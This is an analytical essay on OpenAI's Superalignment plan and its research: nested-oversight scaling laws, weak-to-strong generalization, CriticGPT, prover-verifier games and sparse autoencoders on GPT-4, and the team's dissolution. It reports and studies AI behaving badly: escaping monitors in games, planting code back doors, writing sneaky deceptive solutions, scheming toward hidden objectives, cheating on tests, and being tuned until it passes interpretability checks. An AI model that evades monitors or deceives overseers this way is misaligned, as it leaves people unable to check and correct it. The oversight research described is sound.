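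The last two rows of the table are closer to what Leike and Mowshowitz disagreed about. Leike expected each generation of AI researchers to improve the methods, while Mowshowitz expected the problem to get harder faster than the methods improved. The first handover is much more reliable in the pessimistic case than in the optimistic one, so we would learn little about who was right from success with the first few systems.

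Leike also denied that the plan was a chain of this sort. If people (A) align model B, and B invents a technique that people use to align model C, then "you're still just using A to align C." People can also retrain B. He gave the example of a model trained with RLHF that suggests a way to improve RLHF. Developers can rerun the training with that improvement to get a better-aligned model, which takes only the idea from the old one.

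This is a good answer as long as people understand the idea. If they adopt it mainly because B recommends it, they may adopt B's flaws with it. Compilers can have the same problem. In 1984, Ken Thompson showed how to plant a back door in a compiler so that it reappears in every later version of the compiler built with it, with no trace in the source code. Programmers can look for it by compiling the same source with an unrelated compiler. An equivalent check on AI research would have to come from people, or from systems that don't share the suspect model's flaws.

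Checks also become less useful if developers keep changing a model until it passes. Leike suggested letting the team submit only one model a week to the interpretability researchers. A pass-or-fail answer would then leak at most one bit of information a week about how to get past their tools. He noted that researchers had selected image-recognition models on the ImageNet test set for years without making it useless. Limiting the leak makes it hard to tailor a model to a test, but a bad model can still pass by luck.

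### Small steps or large ones?

The arithmetic so far treats the reliability of a handover as fixed, but developers can choose how large a jump in ability to make. Smaller jumps are safer, but they need more of them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, worked out this trade-off. They model oversight as a game between a "Guard" and a "Houdini", a usually more capable system that tries to evade it. Each has an Elo rating, as in chess, and the Guard wins with probability

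$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

where $E_G$ and $E_H$ are the two ratings. A Houdini rated 400 points higher wins ten games out of eleven. In nested oversight, a system that has been through successful oversight becomes the Guard for the next one, and every step has to succeed.

Let $\Delta$ be the total gap in general ability, $n$ the number of steps, and $b$ the advantage in rating that a Guard has over a Houdini of equal general ability. If general ability helps both roles equally, their model simplifies to

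$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps succeed}) = \left(1+10^{(\Delta/n-b)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

With a gap of 1,200 points, this gives the following chances.

| Steps | Guard has an 800-point advantage | Guard has no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.10% |
| 3 | 75% | 0.08% |
| 7 | 83% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 76% | Almost zero |

When overseers have an advantage at equal ability, splitting the gap into seven steps raises the chance of success from 9% to 83%, but using more than seven starts to lower it. Without that advantage, extra steps only lower the chance. Bootstrapping can only extend an advantage that overseers already have. The contest between attack and defense, which Leike saw as the open question for his plan, therefore matters even more than it first seems.

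To estimate real ratings, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for sabotage in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company. The researchers measured general ability by the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

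"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates that, for a target 400 Elo points above the first overseer, nested oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates were lower for stronger targets. Even the Debate rate is poor, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time.

These numbers are discouraging, but they aren't forecasts of how a real laboratory would do. The researchers told the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be. They also tested single steps, then calculated the results for a series by assuming the steps were independent. They warn that dependencies between steps could make the errors better or worse. In Backdoor Code, stronger models did better at sabotage mostly because more of their code worked, and their working back doors were no harder to detect.

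The study is more useful for its method, which a developer could use to measure whether overseers or evaders gain more from extra ability, and stop if the evaders were gaining more. The required standard might be very high. Engels and colleagues point out that US nuclear reactors must keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year, which makes even a 99% success rate per handover look reckless.

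### Faster alignment or faster AI?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, was puzzled that OpenAI focused so much on automated alignment researchers, since building them seemed basically the same as building AGI. She suggested working directly on training methods, validation and stress tests. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, argued that an AI that automates alignment research would differ little from one that automates capabilities research, so the plan might speed up the progress that made alignment urgent. In his view, Leike had essentially replied that this was "going to happen anyway so it's fine", without explaining why it was fine.

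Leike repeated to Mowshowitz that other people would automate machine learning research regardless, and said his team's job was to make the first capable system trustworthy enough to use for alignment. This largely answers Belrose, because the team would be doing the work she recommended. It only partly answers Ladish, because if automated capabilities research is coming anyway, it is just as dangerous even though Leike's team isn't responsible for it. Mowshowitz called this "an argument in favor of deep pessimism".

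Leike argues that alignment would gain more than machine learning from AI labor because it is the smaller field. This is true only if AI adds similar amounts of labor to both. On Aschenbrenner's figures, adding 50,000 researchers to each field would change the ratio of alignment researchers to people in machine learning from 1:333 to about 1:3. A company can assign the chips that run its AI researchers to either field, so its managers would largely decide whether both get similar amounts of labor.

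Leike had also suggested that automating research might not speed up capabilities much, because progress had come mostly from more computing power. He cited trends in which computing power doubled every 3.4 months and efficiency every 16 months, or about 3.5 and 0.75 doublings a year. But if AI made efficiency research ten times as fast, the combined rate would rise from 4.3 doublings a year to 11. Leike put little weight on his argument, because the trend might not continue.

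Capabilities research is also easier to judge than alignment research. Carlsmith points out that it has many clear metrics that researchers can try to improve. A reader's comment under the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that revenue, and later chip and electricity production, can show whether capabilities work is succeeding, while alignment depends on human judgment that may be faulty. A company that ruins a training run can try again, but it may not get another chance after trusting a flawed safety argument. Simon Lermen (2026) also expects automation to speed up capabilities more than alignment in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*.

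Carlsmith finds some comfort in the same problems getting in the way of commercial work. Companies don't want models that flatter them about a business plan or cheat on coding tests, so they have a strong incentive to improve evaluation. But he worries that they may do it too late, after spending most of the available time on tasks that are easy to score. His worry is a good reason to limit how companies use automated researchers, but it doesn't show that automated researchers can't do alignment.

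### The circle in the evidence

The prerequisite argument identifies a real circularity in how people would know that the plan had worked. The worries about danger, accumulated errors and capabilities concern timing, reliability and the use of resources. They may be harder to overcome in practice, but they don't require anyone to assume what they are trying to show.

OpenAI could build an automated researcher without having solved the alignment of superintelligence. People would have to know that its research was sound before acting on it. Using AI this way isn't circular if they can check the research themselves. Otherwise, they need evidence that the system that produced it can be trusted, and the process becomes circular if that evidence comes from tests they also can't check, because AI systems designed or interpreted them.

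Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a detective who hears a long and consistent alibi. The detective believes it partly because the suspect probably couldn't have made up so much detail. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the detail would prove very little. How much the alibi proves depends on what the detective already knows about the suspect.

Honest AI systems wouldn't fully remove the problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) examines a plan in which developers build agents to do empirical alignment work and confirm that the agents aren't scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The paper argues that even agents that aren't scheming could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments, because alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks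 that are hard to supervise. Those assessments could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system by accident.

A scheming test is less reassuring than it sounds. It might show that a system is acting in good faith, but people also need to know that its judgment is good. On a fuzzy question, they can't easily measure its judgment unless they can recognise a good answer. Bowkis and colleagues also define scheming in a way that lets a system cheat on individual tasks without counting as scheming.

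People can avoid circularity if they keep some source of evidence that doesn't depend on the AI's trustworthiness. Carlsmith therefore wants to automate empirical alignment research first, because people can check much of it by experiment. They could then use a huge amount of this automated labor to test ways of judging conceptual research, which people often have to evaluate mainly by careful thought. He also distinguishes an alignment MVP from what he calls "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. Until then, people can still reject results they have no independent reason to believe.

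Using AI to align AI works only if methods that succeed on questions people can check also succeed on questions they can't. Nobody can test that directly on the questions that matter most, but researchers can create easier versions of the problem by hiding answers they already know, as the Superalignment team did in its best-known experiment.

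## What did the team find out before it was dissolved?

In that experiment, a small language model stood in for the human supervisors and a much larger one for the superintelligence. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained the large model on the small model's answers, including its mistakes, and measured how far it outperformed the small model. Burns previewed the results in a talk of the same title, where he called this the Superalignment team's first paper. Three more of the team's papers came out in June and July 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded it.

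### A small teacher and a large student

The experiment had three steps.

1. The researchers trained a small model on a task using correct answers, then had it label new examples. Its score on the task is the weak score.
2. They trained a large model on those labels. Its score is the weak-to-strong score.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do the task. This is the strong ceiling.

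They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong score} - \text{weak score}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak score}}$$

Suppose the teacher scores 60, the student scores 76 and the ceiling is 80. The student has gained 16 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.8. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. Because the measure is relative, scores of 90, 90.8 and 91 would also give 0.8, although the student would have gained less than a point.

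It isn't obvious that a student should beat its teacher. With unlimited data, a student trained to match the teacher's labels would copy the teacher perfectly and do no better. But Burns and colleagues hoped that the large model had already learned most of what it needed before seeing any labels, which would then only have to show it which task to do. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also represents internally whether the code does what the user asked.

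The team used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. It tested them on 22 language tasks, including sentiment and commonsense reasoning, all turned into questions with two possible answers. In the chess task, the models had to find the best first move in a puzzle. In the reward modelling task, they had to predict which ChatGPT response a person would prefer.

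| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | Effect of the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80%, with the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Clear gains, especially for large students |
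| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | 10 to 20 points more |

An auxiliary confidence loss produced the strong results on language tasks. Plain training penalises the student for disagreeing with a label. The confidence loss adds a term that strengthens the student's own prediction, even when it contradicts the label. If the student strongly favours "true" and the teacher's label is "false", the two terms pull in opposite directions, and the student may keep its answer. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) reports that, on language tasks, a GPT-2-level model could elicit "most of GPT‑4’s capabilities", close to GPT-3.5's level. However, the confidence loss made small students slightly worse.

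The team tested bootstrapping, the central idea of the plan. In chess, students learned well from slightly smaller teachers but badly from much smaller ones, so Burns and colleagues put two models of intermediate size between the first teacher and the final student, and each model taught the next. Accuracy then kept rising with the size of the student, instead of levelling off as it had before. Bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. In those tasks, a large difference in size between teacher and student had been no harder to overcome than a small one, so there was little to gain from adding models in between.

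### The case closest to RLHF

Results were worst on reward modelling, the task that matters most for OpenAI's claim that existing methods would not scale. If the teacher scored 60 and the ceiling was 80, a student that recovered 10% of the gap would score 62.

The researchers improved on this by first training the large model on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences. That added 10 to 20 points of PGR. PGR reached 30% to 40% when they also stopped training at the ideal moment, but they called this "cheating" because finding that moment requires correct answers, which human supervisors of a superintelligence would not have. Some of the conversations may have contained responses written by people or stronger models, which would give the large model extra help.

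Burns and colleagues concluded that simple RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. OpenAI had said much the same in July, more firmly but without experimental evidence. The result supports the claim that weak supervision alone is not enough, but it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from the weak supervisor and how much from the task. Burns and colleagues did not know why reward modelling went so much worse than the language tasks. One possible explanation is that a large model already knows the answer to a science question, whereas a particular group of raters' preferences are partly a matter of taste, which the model has to learn from the labels.

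The team also measured only how accurately the reward model predicted preferences, and left reinforcement learning for future work. The student recovered only 10% of the gap even without that stage, which amplifies consistent errors.

Even a PGR of 1 would have meant less here than on the other tasks. The "correct" answers were human preferences, so a student with that score would predict human raters as well as a reward model trained directly on their judgments. That would usefully reduce human labelling, but it would not show that the student could judge work that the raters couldn't.

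### Would a superintelligence copy our mistakes?

The researchers gave two main reasons why their results might be too optimistic. The first is that a superintelligence, having learned from a great deal of human text, would probably be very good at predicting what people think. It might therefore learn to imitate its supervisors' answers, whereas GPT-4 had no comparable practice at imitating small language models.

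The students already copied some of their teachers' mistakes. In many cases, a student agreed with its teacher more often than the teacher was right. If a teacher is right 60% of the time and the student agrees with it 75% of the time, at least 15% of the student's answers must repeat the teacher's mistakes. Larger students repeated fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones, which is encouraging unless it happened only because small models' errors are unfamiliar to large ones.

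To test this, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding the teacher's answer to every question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" With plain training, average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046. The test is extreme, since no superintelligence would be given its supervisor's answer with every question, but it shows that the impressive result on language tasks depended on the teacher's mistakes being hard to copy.

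The kind of error in the teacher's labels mattered as well as the number. When the researchers replaced a teacher's errors with the same number of random ones, the student mostly ignored them and became much more accurate than its labels. When they built a teacher whose errors the student could reproduce exactly, the student gained very little. Human raters make careless errors and also share biases. A superintelligence might ignore the careless errors but could learn the biases.

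The other reason for caution is that GPT-4 had probably seen people doing similar tasks in its pretraining data. Nobody can show a model examples of superhuman alignment research, so that ability might be harder to bring out. The researchers ran a small test of this using AlexNet, an old image classifier, to teach models that had learned from pictures without labels. These models still recovered about half of the gap, so the effect does not require a model to have seen the task done before, although classifying pictures is far from an ability that no human has.

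These experiments tested one step of the plan, getting the first automated researcher to use its abilities as people intend. Burns and colleagues also listed other assumptions behind the plan, without claiming they were valid: the pretrained model would not already be deceptive, something like honesty would be a natural concept for it, and the supervisors might only have to bridge a gap of about 10,000 times in effective computing power. No student in the experiments had a reason to hide what it could do, so a high PGR is weak evidence about a model that has such a reason.

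Later theoretical work supports some of their warnings. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions,

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{disagreement between them}$$

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. This bound is useful because people can measure disagreement without knowing the correct answers. It depends heavily on its assumptions, however, since in general a student may disagree with its teacher because the student is wrong. The paper also finds that the teacher must already be good, including at judging how confident to be, and that too much training on the teacher's labels makes the student overfit to them. Weak-to-strong methods would then still need the best human supervision available, which scalable oversight was meant to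 provide.

The experiment needs no human raters and produces a single score, so other researchers can repeat it cheaply, and AI agents have since worked on it too. Through *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, offered outside researchers $10 million for work on weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability, scalable oversight and related problems. Academic labs, non-profits and individuals could get between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students could get one-year fellowships worth $150,000. On the application page, OpenAI called alignment "a solvable machine learning problem", though one that needed new breakthroughs. In July the company had said only "tractable". The weak-to-strong results did not justify the change to "solvable", since Burns and colleagues thought that solving superalignment would take "qualitatively new techniques".

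### Critics that find bugs

OpenAI published the team's main result on scalable oversight in late June 2024, about six weeks after Leike and Sutskever left. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to critique ChatGPT's answers. They worked mostly on Python code from ChatGPT's real training data.

The researchers needed known bugs, so they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into code written by ChatGPT and describe each as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors were also meant to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF. This worked even though the critics were better than people at finding bugs, because a contractor who has planted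 a bug can easily tell whether a critique mentions it.

Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely beat the models, but these reviewers were the contractors OpenAI actually used.

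OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that people with help from CriticGPT outperformed those without it 60% of the time. But CriticGPT also invented bugs. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones, so their main contribution was to throw out false alarms. That depends on understanding the critic's claims, which gets harder as the code gets more complex.

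The researchers then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in hand, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison probably exaggerates how much the critiques helped people find errors, because CriticGPT also selected which answers they reviewed. It is still good evidence that human raters were missing errors in 2024, on tasks well short of superhuman.

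This was a much more realistic test of scalable oversight than the team's earlier work on summaries, but it left out the key comparison, between a model trained with critic-assisted ratings and one trained without them, because that experiment would have cost too much. McAleese and colleagues warned that critics could introduce consistent biases, which might make RLHF worse. The code samples were also short, and the people who planted the bugs were less capable than the critic at some of this work, whereas a model more capable than its critic might hide a flaw across many files.

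### Answers that a weaker judge can check

Developers can also make oversight easier by training a model to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model without this aim, rewarding it only for getting grade-school maths problems right. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

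Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round they trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained the prover in two roles. It was rewarded in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The next verifier trained on solutions from both roles, so it learned from the tricks that had fooled earlier verifiers.

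Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. People could check the final helpful solutions about as well as the original model's, although no human had taken part in the training. But the helpful prover was less accurate than the model rewarded only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". In a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed, people also found the sneaky solutions harder to catch in later rounds.

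The game worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily. Poor tuning might explain both failures. If it doesn't, a judge can be much weaker than the system it checks, but there is a limit to how much weaker.

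Leike's premise was that checking work is easier than doing it, and the experiment suggests that what developers reward can determine whether this stays true. This matters more now that developers train models on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, because rewarding only correctness made the solutions in this experiment unreadable. But Kirchner and colleagues needed the correct answers to train both models, so they did not test the method on questions whose answers nobody knows.

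### Looking inside GPT-4

The plan's validation step also relied on interpretability, which OpenAI had tried on GPT-2's neurons with mostly poor results. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) studied interpretability on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They thanked another OpenAI researcher for supporting the work after Leike and Sutskever left.

At each word or part of a word, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, $x$. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so the list is hard to read. A sparse autoencoder re-describes it using a far longer list, $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero:

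$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The researchers train the two matrices, $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the offset $b$ to make the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$. They hope each entry of $z$, called a feature, will stand for one recognisable concept. Their largest autoencoder had 16 million features and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activity. Only 7% of its features never became active, whereas up to 90% were useless in versions without the team's improvements.

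To see how much the features captured, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's internal state at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model pretrained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The autoencoder scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage with that of deleting the internal state altogether. The first figure is the better guide for safety, because the features missed a good deal of what made GPT-4 better than a model trained with much less computing power, and the missing part could include something dangerous.

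Many of the features the team found, especially in GPT-4, did not respond to a single clear concept. An explanation of a feature could also score well despite being too broad. One feature became active after "don't stop" or "can't stop", but the explanation that it responded to every "stop" could still score well. A safety team could similarly label a feature "deception" when it responds to something narrower. Larger models also needed larger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy, and adding features to the autoencoder helped less.

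The work made interpretability practical on a much bigger model. Anthropic had announced a similar result for one of its Claude models a few weeks earlier, as the software developer Willison pointed out in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*. Gao and colleagues measured how well the features described GPT-4, but did not test whether anyone could use them to catch a misaligned model. The sneaky prover was the closest the four papers came to Leike's planned test on deliberately misaligned models, and it only wrote wrong answers to children's maths problems.

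## Why was the target dropped?

Nothing in the four papers forced OpenAI to drop its 2027 target. Leike's schedule gave the team until mid-2025 just to work out which techniques might align an automated researcher, and OpenAI disbanded the team a year before that deadline. The trouble began in November 2023 with a fight over who should run the company.

### From the board crisis to the resignations

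That month OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, who sat on the board, voted for the firing and told Altman about it. The staff rebelled, the company rehired Altman within days, and Sutskever posted that he "deeply regretted" his part in it. Sutskever lost his board seat. He formally stayed at OpenAI until May, but unnamed people told Kahn that he never returned to work. According to some reports, he co-led the team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this and said he had no access to the team's work after Thanksgiving. If they are right, Leike led the team alone for more than half of its ten months.

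Sutskever had doubts about Altman before the team existed. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in 2026, and Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the firing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. That dates his concerns to late 2022, more than six months before he agreed to lead a four-year project that depended on Altman's support.

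Safety was part of the dispute, but superalignment in particular was not. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the warning signs that led the board to act. Microsoft had released an early version of the model there without completing a required safety review.

Other safety researchers left in early 2024. Fortune (2024) listed William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner. OpenAI reportedly fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information. Kokotajlo told the news site Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle AGI responsibly.

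On Tuesday 14 May, Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and Leike immediately followed with a post that read "I resigned". (Kahn dates Leike's announcement to Friday, but Fortune had quoted the post two days earlier.) On Friday, the day after his last day at work, Leike gave his reasons in a longer thread. Editor & Publisher, a trade magazine for the press, reported his statement that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and at times had to fight for computing power, and that the research was getting harder to do. He also wrote that safety culture and processes had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

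Leike used "harder" to mean harder to do at OpenAI. He complained about priorities and resources, and didn't claim that alignment had turned out to be a bigger problem than he thought in 2023. He seems to have thought the company could still be fixed, because he ended by telling its employees that he believed they could bring about the cultural change it needed.

### Where the work went

On the day of Leike's thread, Goldman (2024) wrote in Fortune, citing a Bloomberg report, that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into broader research efforts. The company told the remaining members it was reassigning them.

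Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied publicly to Leike that the company had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and world-class security, and they expected empirical understanding to help them decide what to do next. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would do much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on making future models safe. Neither man mentions 2027 in the passages Kahn quotes.

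OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its main research arm rather than keep them isolated, according to Holmes in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, a column for the technology publication The Information. There is a reasonable case for this, because people who work alongside the teams building the newest models can try their methods on those models early. Leike had said that his methods would have to start working on a model such as GPT-5. But Holmes also thought critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. The reorganisation also left no team responsible for meeting the 2027 date, so nobody would have to report that the work was behind.

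Spreading alignment researchers through a company can't work well if they leave, and many of the team's researchers did. John Schulman, another co-founder, was due to take over Leike's responsibilities, but by late August he had left too. Fortune (2024) listed him among the departures, along with Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu and several others. Burns was first author on the weak-to-strong paper and Kirchner on the paper about answers that a weaker judge can check, so within about three months of the team's dissolution, OpenAI had lost the lead authors on two of the team's four main papers.

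In September 2024, OpenAI created a "mission alignment" team to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not to continue the earlier technical work. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in 2026 that OpenAI had broken up this team as well, moved its seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI called the change routine and did not specify the new placements, according to a news aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*. Because the team wasn't set up to do technical research, its end is poor evidence about that research, even though the two dissolutions look like a pattern.

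A company can do alignment research without a team named after it, so OpenAI's organisation chart is weak evidence of how much it now does. TechCrunch reported during the Musk trial that OpenAI publishes evaluations of its models and a safety framework but declined to comment on its current approach to AGI alignment. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness, and Altman said the hire would let him "sleep better tonight". Preparedness work mostly involves measuring a model's dangerous abilities and choosing safeguards, which is useful whether or not anyone knows how to align a superintelligence.

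### What became of the 20%

When OpenAI made its pledge in 2023, Leike tweeted that he was "impressed that OpenAI is willing to allocate resources at this scale", AIwire reported. Within a year he was publicly complaining of a shortage of resources.

About half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never set the promised compute aside and instead gave the team a much smaller amount through its ordinary budget, which managers reassess every quarter. Researchers who need more between budget meetings can ask for "flex" compute, but the sources said the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

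Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their equity. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to take back the vested equity of former employees who criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never enforced it. The sources' fear was understandable, but their anonymity means outsiders can't tell which of them had seen the budgets. Leike, writing under his own name, made the milder claim that the team was "sometimes" struggling for compute.

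In 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in a New Yorker article about Altman that the team got only 1 to 2% of the company's compute, according to four unnamed people who had worked on the team or closely with it. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Farrow and Marantz also report that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Mowshowitz (TheZvi) quotes the passage at length in *OpenAI #16*, and Tech Brew, a trade newsletter, summarises it.

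Some of these four people may have been among Kahn's sources, so the second report is not fully independent of the first. Still, two groups of reporters, two years apart, heard much the same story, and it fits what Leike said publicly.

The size of the shortfall depends on how one reads the pledge. If we assume for simplicity that OpenAI's total compute stayed at its July 2023 level, the three possible readings give very different answers.

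| Reading of the pledge | Due in the first year | How much of that 1 to 2% would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of the four years | 20% | 5 to 10% |
| 5% in each year | 5% | 20 to 40% |
| 1 or 2% a year at first, and the bulk in the fourth year | 1 to 2% | Roughly all |

In reality the total was growing, so 1% of it was a larger amount in 2024 than in 2023. If the total had doubled, the figures in the first two rows would also double, and OpenAI would still have fallen short on both readings. On the third reading, it would have been roughly on schedule when it closed the team. But that reading is hard to believe if Murati said what Farrow and Marantz report, because someone who expected a huge increase in the fourth year would have told Leike to wait.

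OpenAI pledged the compute to the problem and not just to this team, so other groups may well have used some of it on work that counts toward the pledge. But that would make up a gap this large only if most of OpenAI's work on superalignment happened outside the Superalignment team.

Although OpenAI didn't keep the promise, Leike told Farrow and Marantz that it was "a pretty effective retention tool". TheZvi was angriest that OpenAI had volunteered the number, researchers had made decisions because of it, and an executive then told them it had never been realistic. If Murati was right, the episode is also relevant to the four-year target, because OpenAI announced the date and the compute as parts of one plan, and at least one senior executive did not think the compute promise was realistic.

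The courts have not settled any of this. A jury sided with OpenAI against Musk, who said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). But Musk sought damages and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, so the jury did not have to decide whether a research team had received its chips.

### Did OpenAI ever withdraw the target?

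As of 2 September 2026, OpenAI's post announcing the target still stated the four-year goal in the present tense and invited researchers to apply for jobs. It had no notice that the team had closed, that both its leaders had left or that the goal had changed.

The claim that OpenAI dropped the target is an inference, but a fairly safe one even without an announcement. The company closed the team that held the target, and its leaders described a different way of working when they replied to Leike.

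Leike had told Filan that if the team missed its goal, "we have to tell the public". The deadline is not until mid-2027, so no announcement is due yet, but he made that commitment for a team that no longer exists, at a company he has since left. His resignation thread may be the closest thing to the admission he had in mind, since he said publicly that the work was in trouble. However, he was leaving the company when he wrote it, and he did not address whether four years had been realistic.

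Openly withdrawing the 2027 target would have been more useful than silence. If OpenAI had said that it no longer expected to meet it and explained why, other researchers could have learned whether the obstacle was scientific.

### Two markets that measured the team

The betting site Manifold had two markets on the project, and both resolved to no within a week of the resignations. Judging by the markets' rules, these outcomes do not seem to be a verdict on the research.

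The prediction market *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* closed on 17 May. Its creator was looking for an advance as important for alignment as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was for deep learning. Examples included editing GPT-3's weights to make it carry a digit two places over instead of one when it adds, and solving polysemanticity, the tendency of a single neuron to respond to many unrelated things. But the rules also stated that the market would resolve to no if the team dissolved or significantly reorganised before announcing such a breakthrough, so the dissolution settled it without anyone having to assess the research. The team's paper on reading GPT-4's internal states, which tackles polysemanticity directly, came out the following month, too late for traders to consider. By its own account,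 the paper fell well short of a solution.

The market *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* had similar rules. It would resolve to no if the team dissolved and Yudkowsky did not believe that it had already succeeded. After the dissolution, a trader who had bet 10,000 units of play money on failure asked whether the market could close. The creator would have preferred to hear from Yudkowsky directly but decided that one of his retweets was enough, and closed it on 20 May. The result shows that the team broke up and, less certainly, that Yudkowsky did not think it had solved alignment in ten months, something nobody had claimed it had done.

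Rules like these also make success look less likely from the start. Suppose a trader gives an intact team a 15% chance of success and thinks the team has a one-in-three chance of breaking up first. The trader should pay only 10% (0.15 × 2/3), and someone who reads the price as an estimate of difficulty will think the problem is harder than the trader does.

### Four explanations, and what they imply about difficulty

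If the target was dropped because alignment proved harder than expected, that would be important evidence, because it would come from people who had worked on the problem full time. There is little sign that this happened. The team's poor results on reward modelling only confirmed what OpenAI had already announced about RLHF. Neither leader gave up on the subject. Leike continued working on alignment at Anthropic, and Sutskever co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. They may have decided that four years was too short, but if they had just found the problem hopeless, they would probably have done something else.

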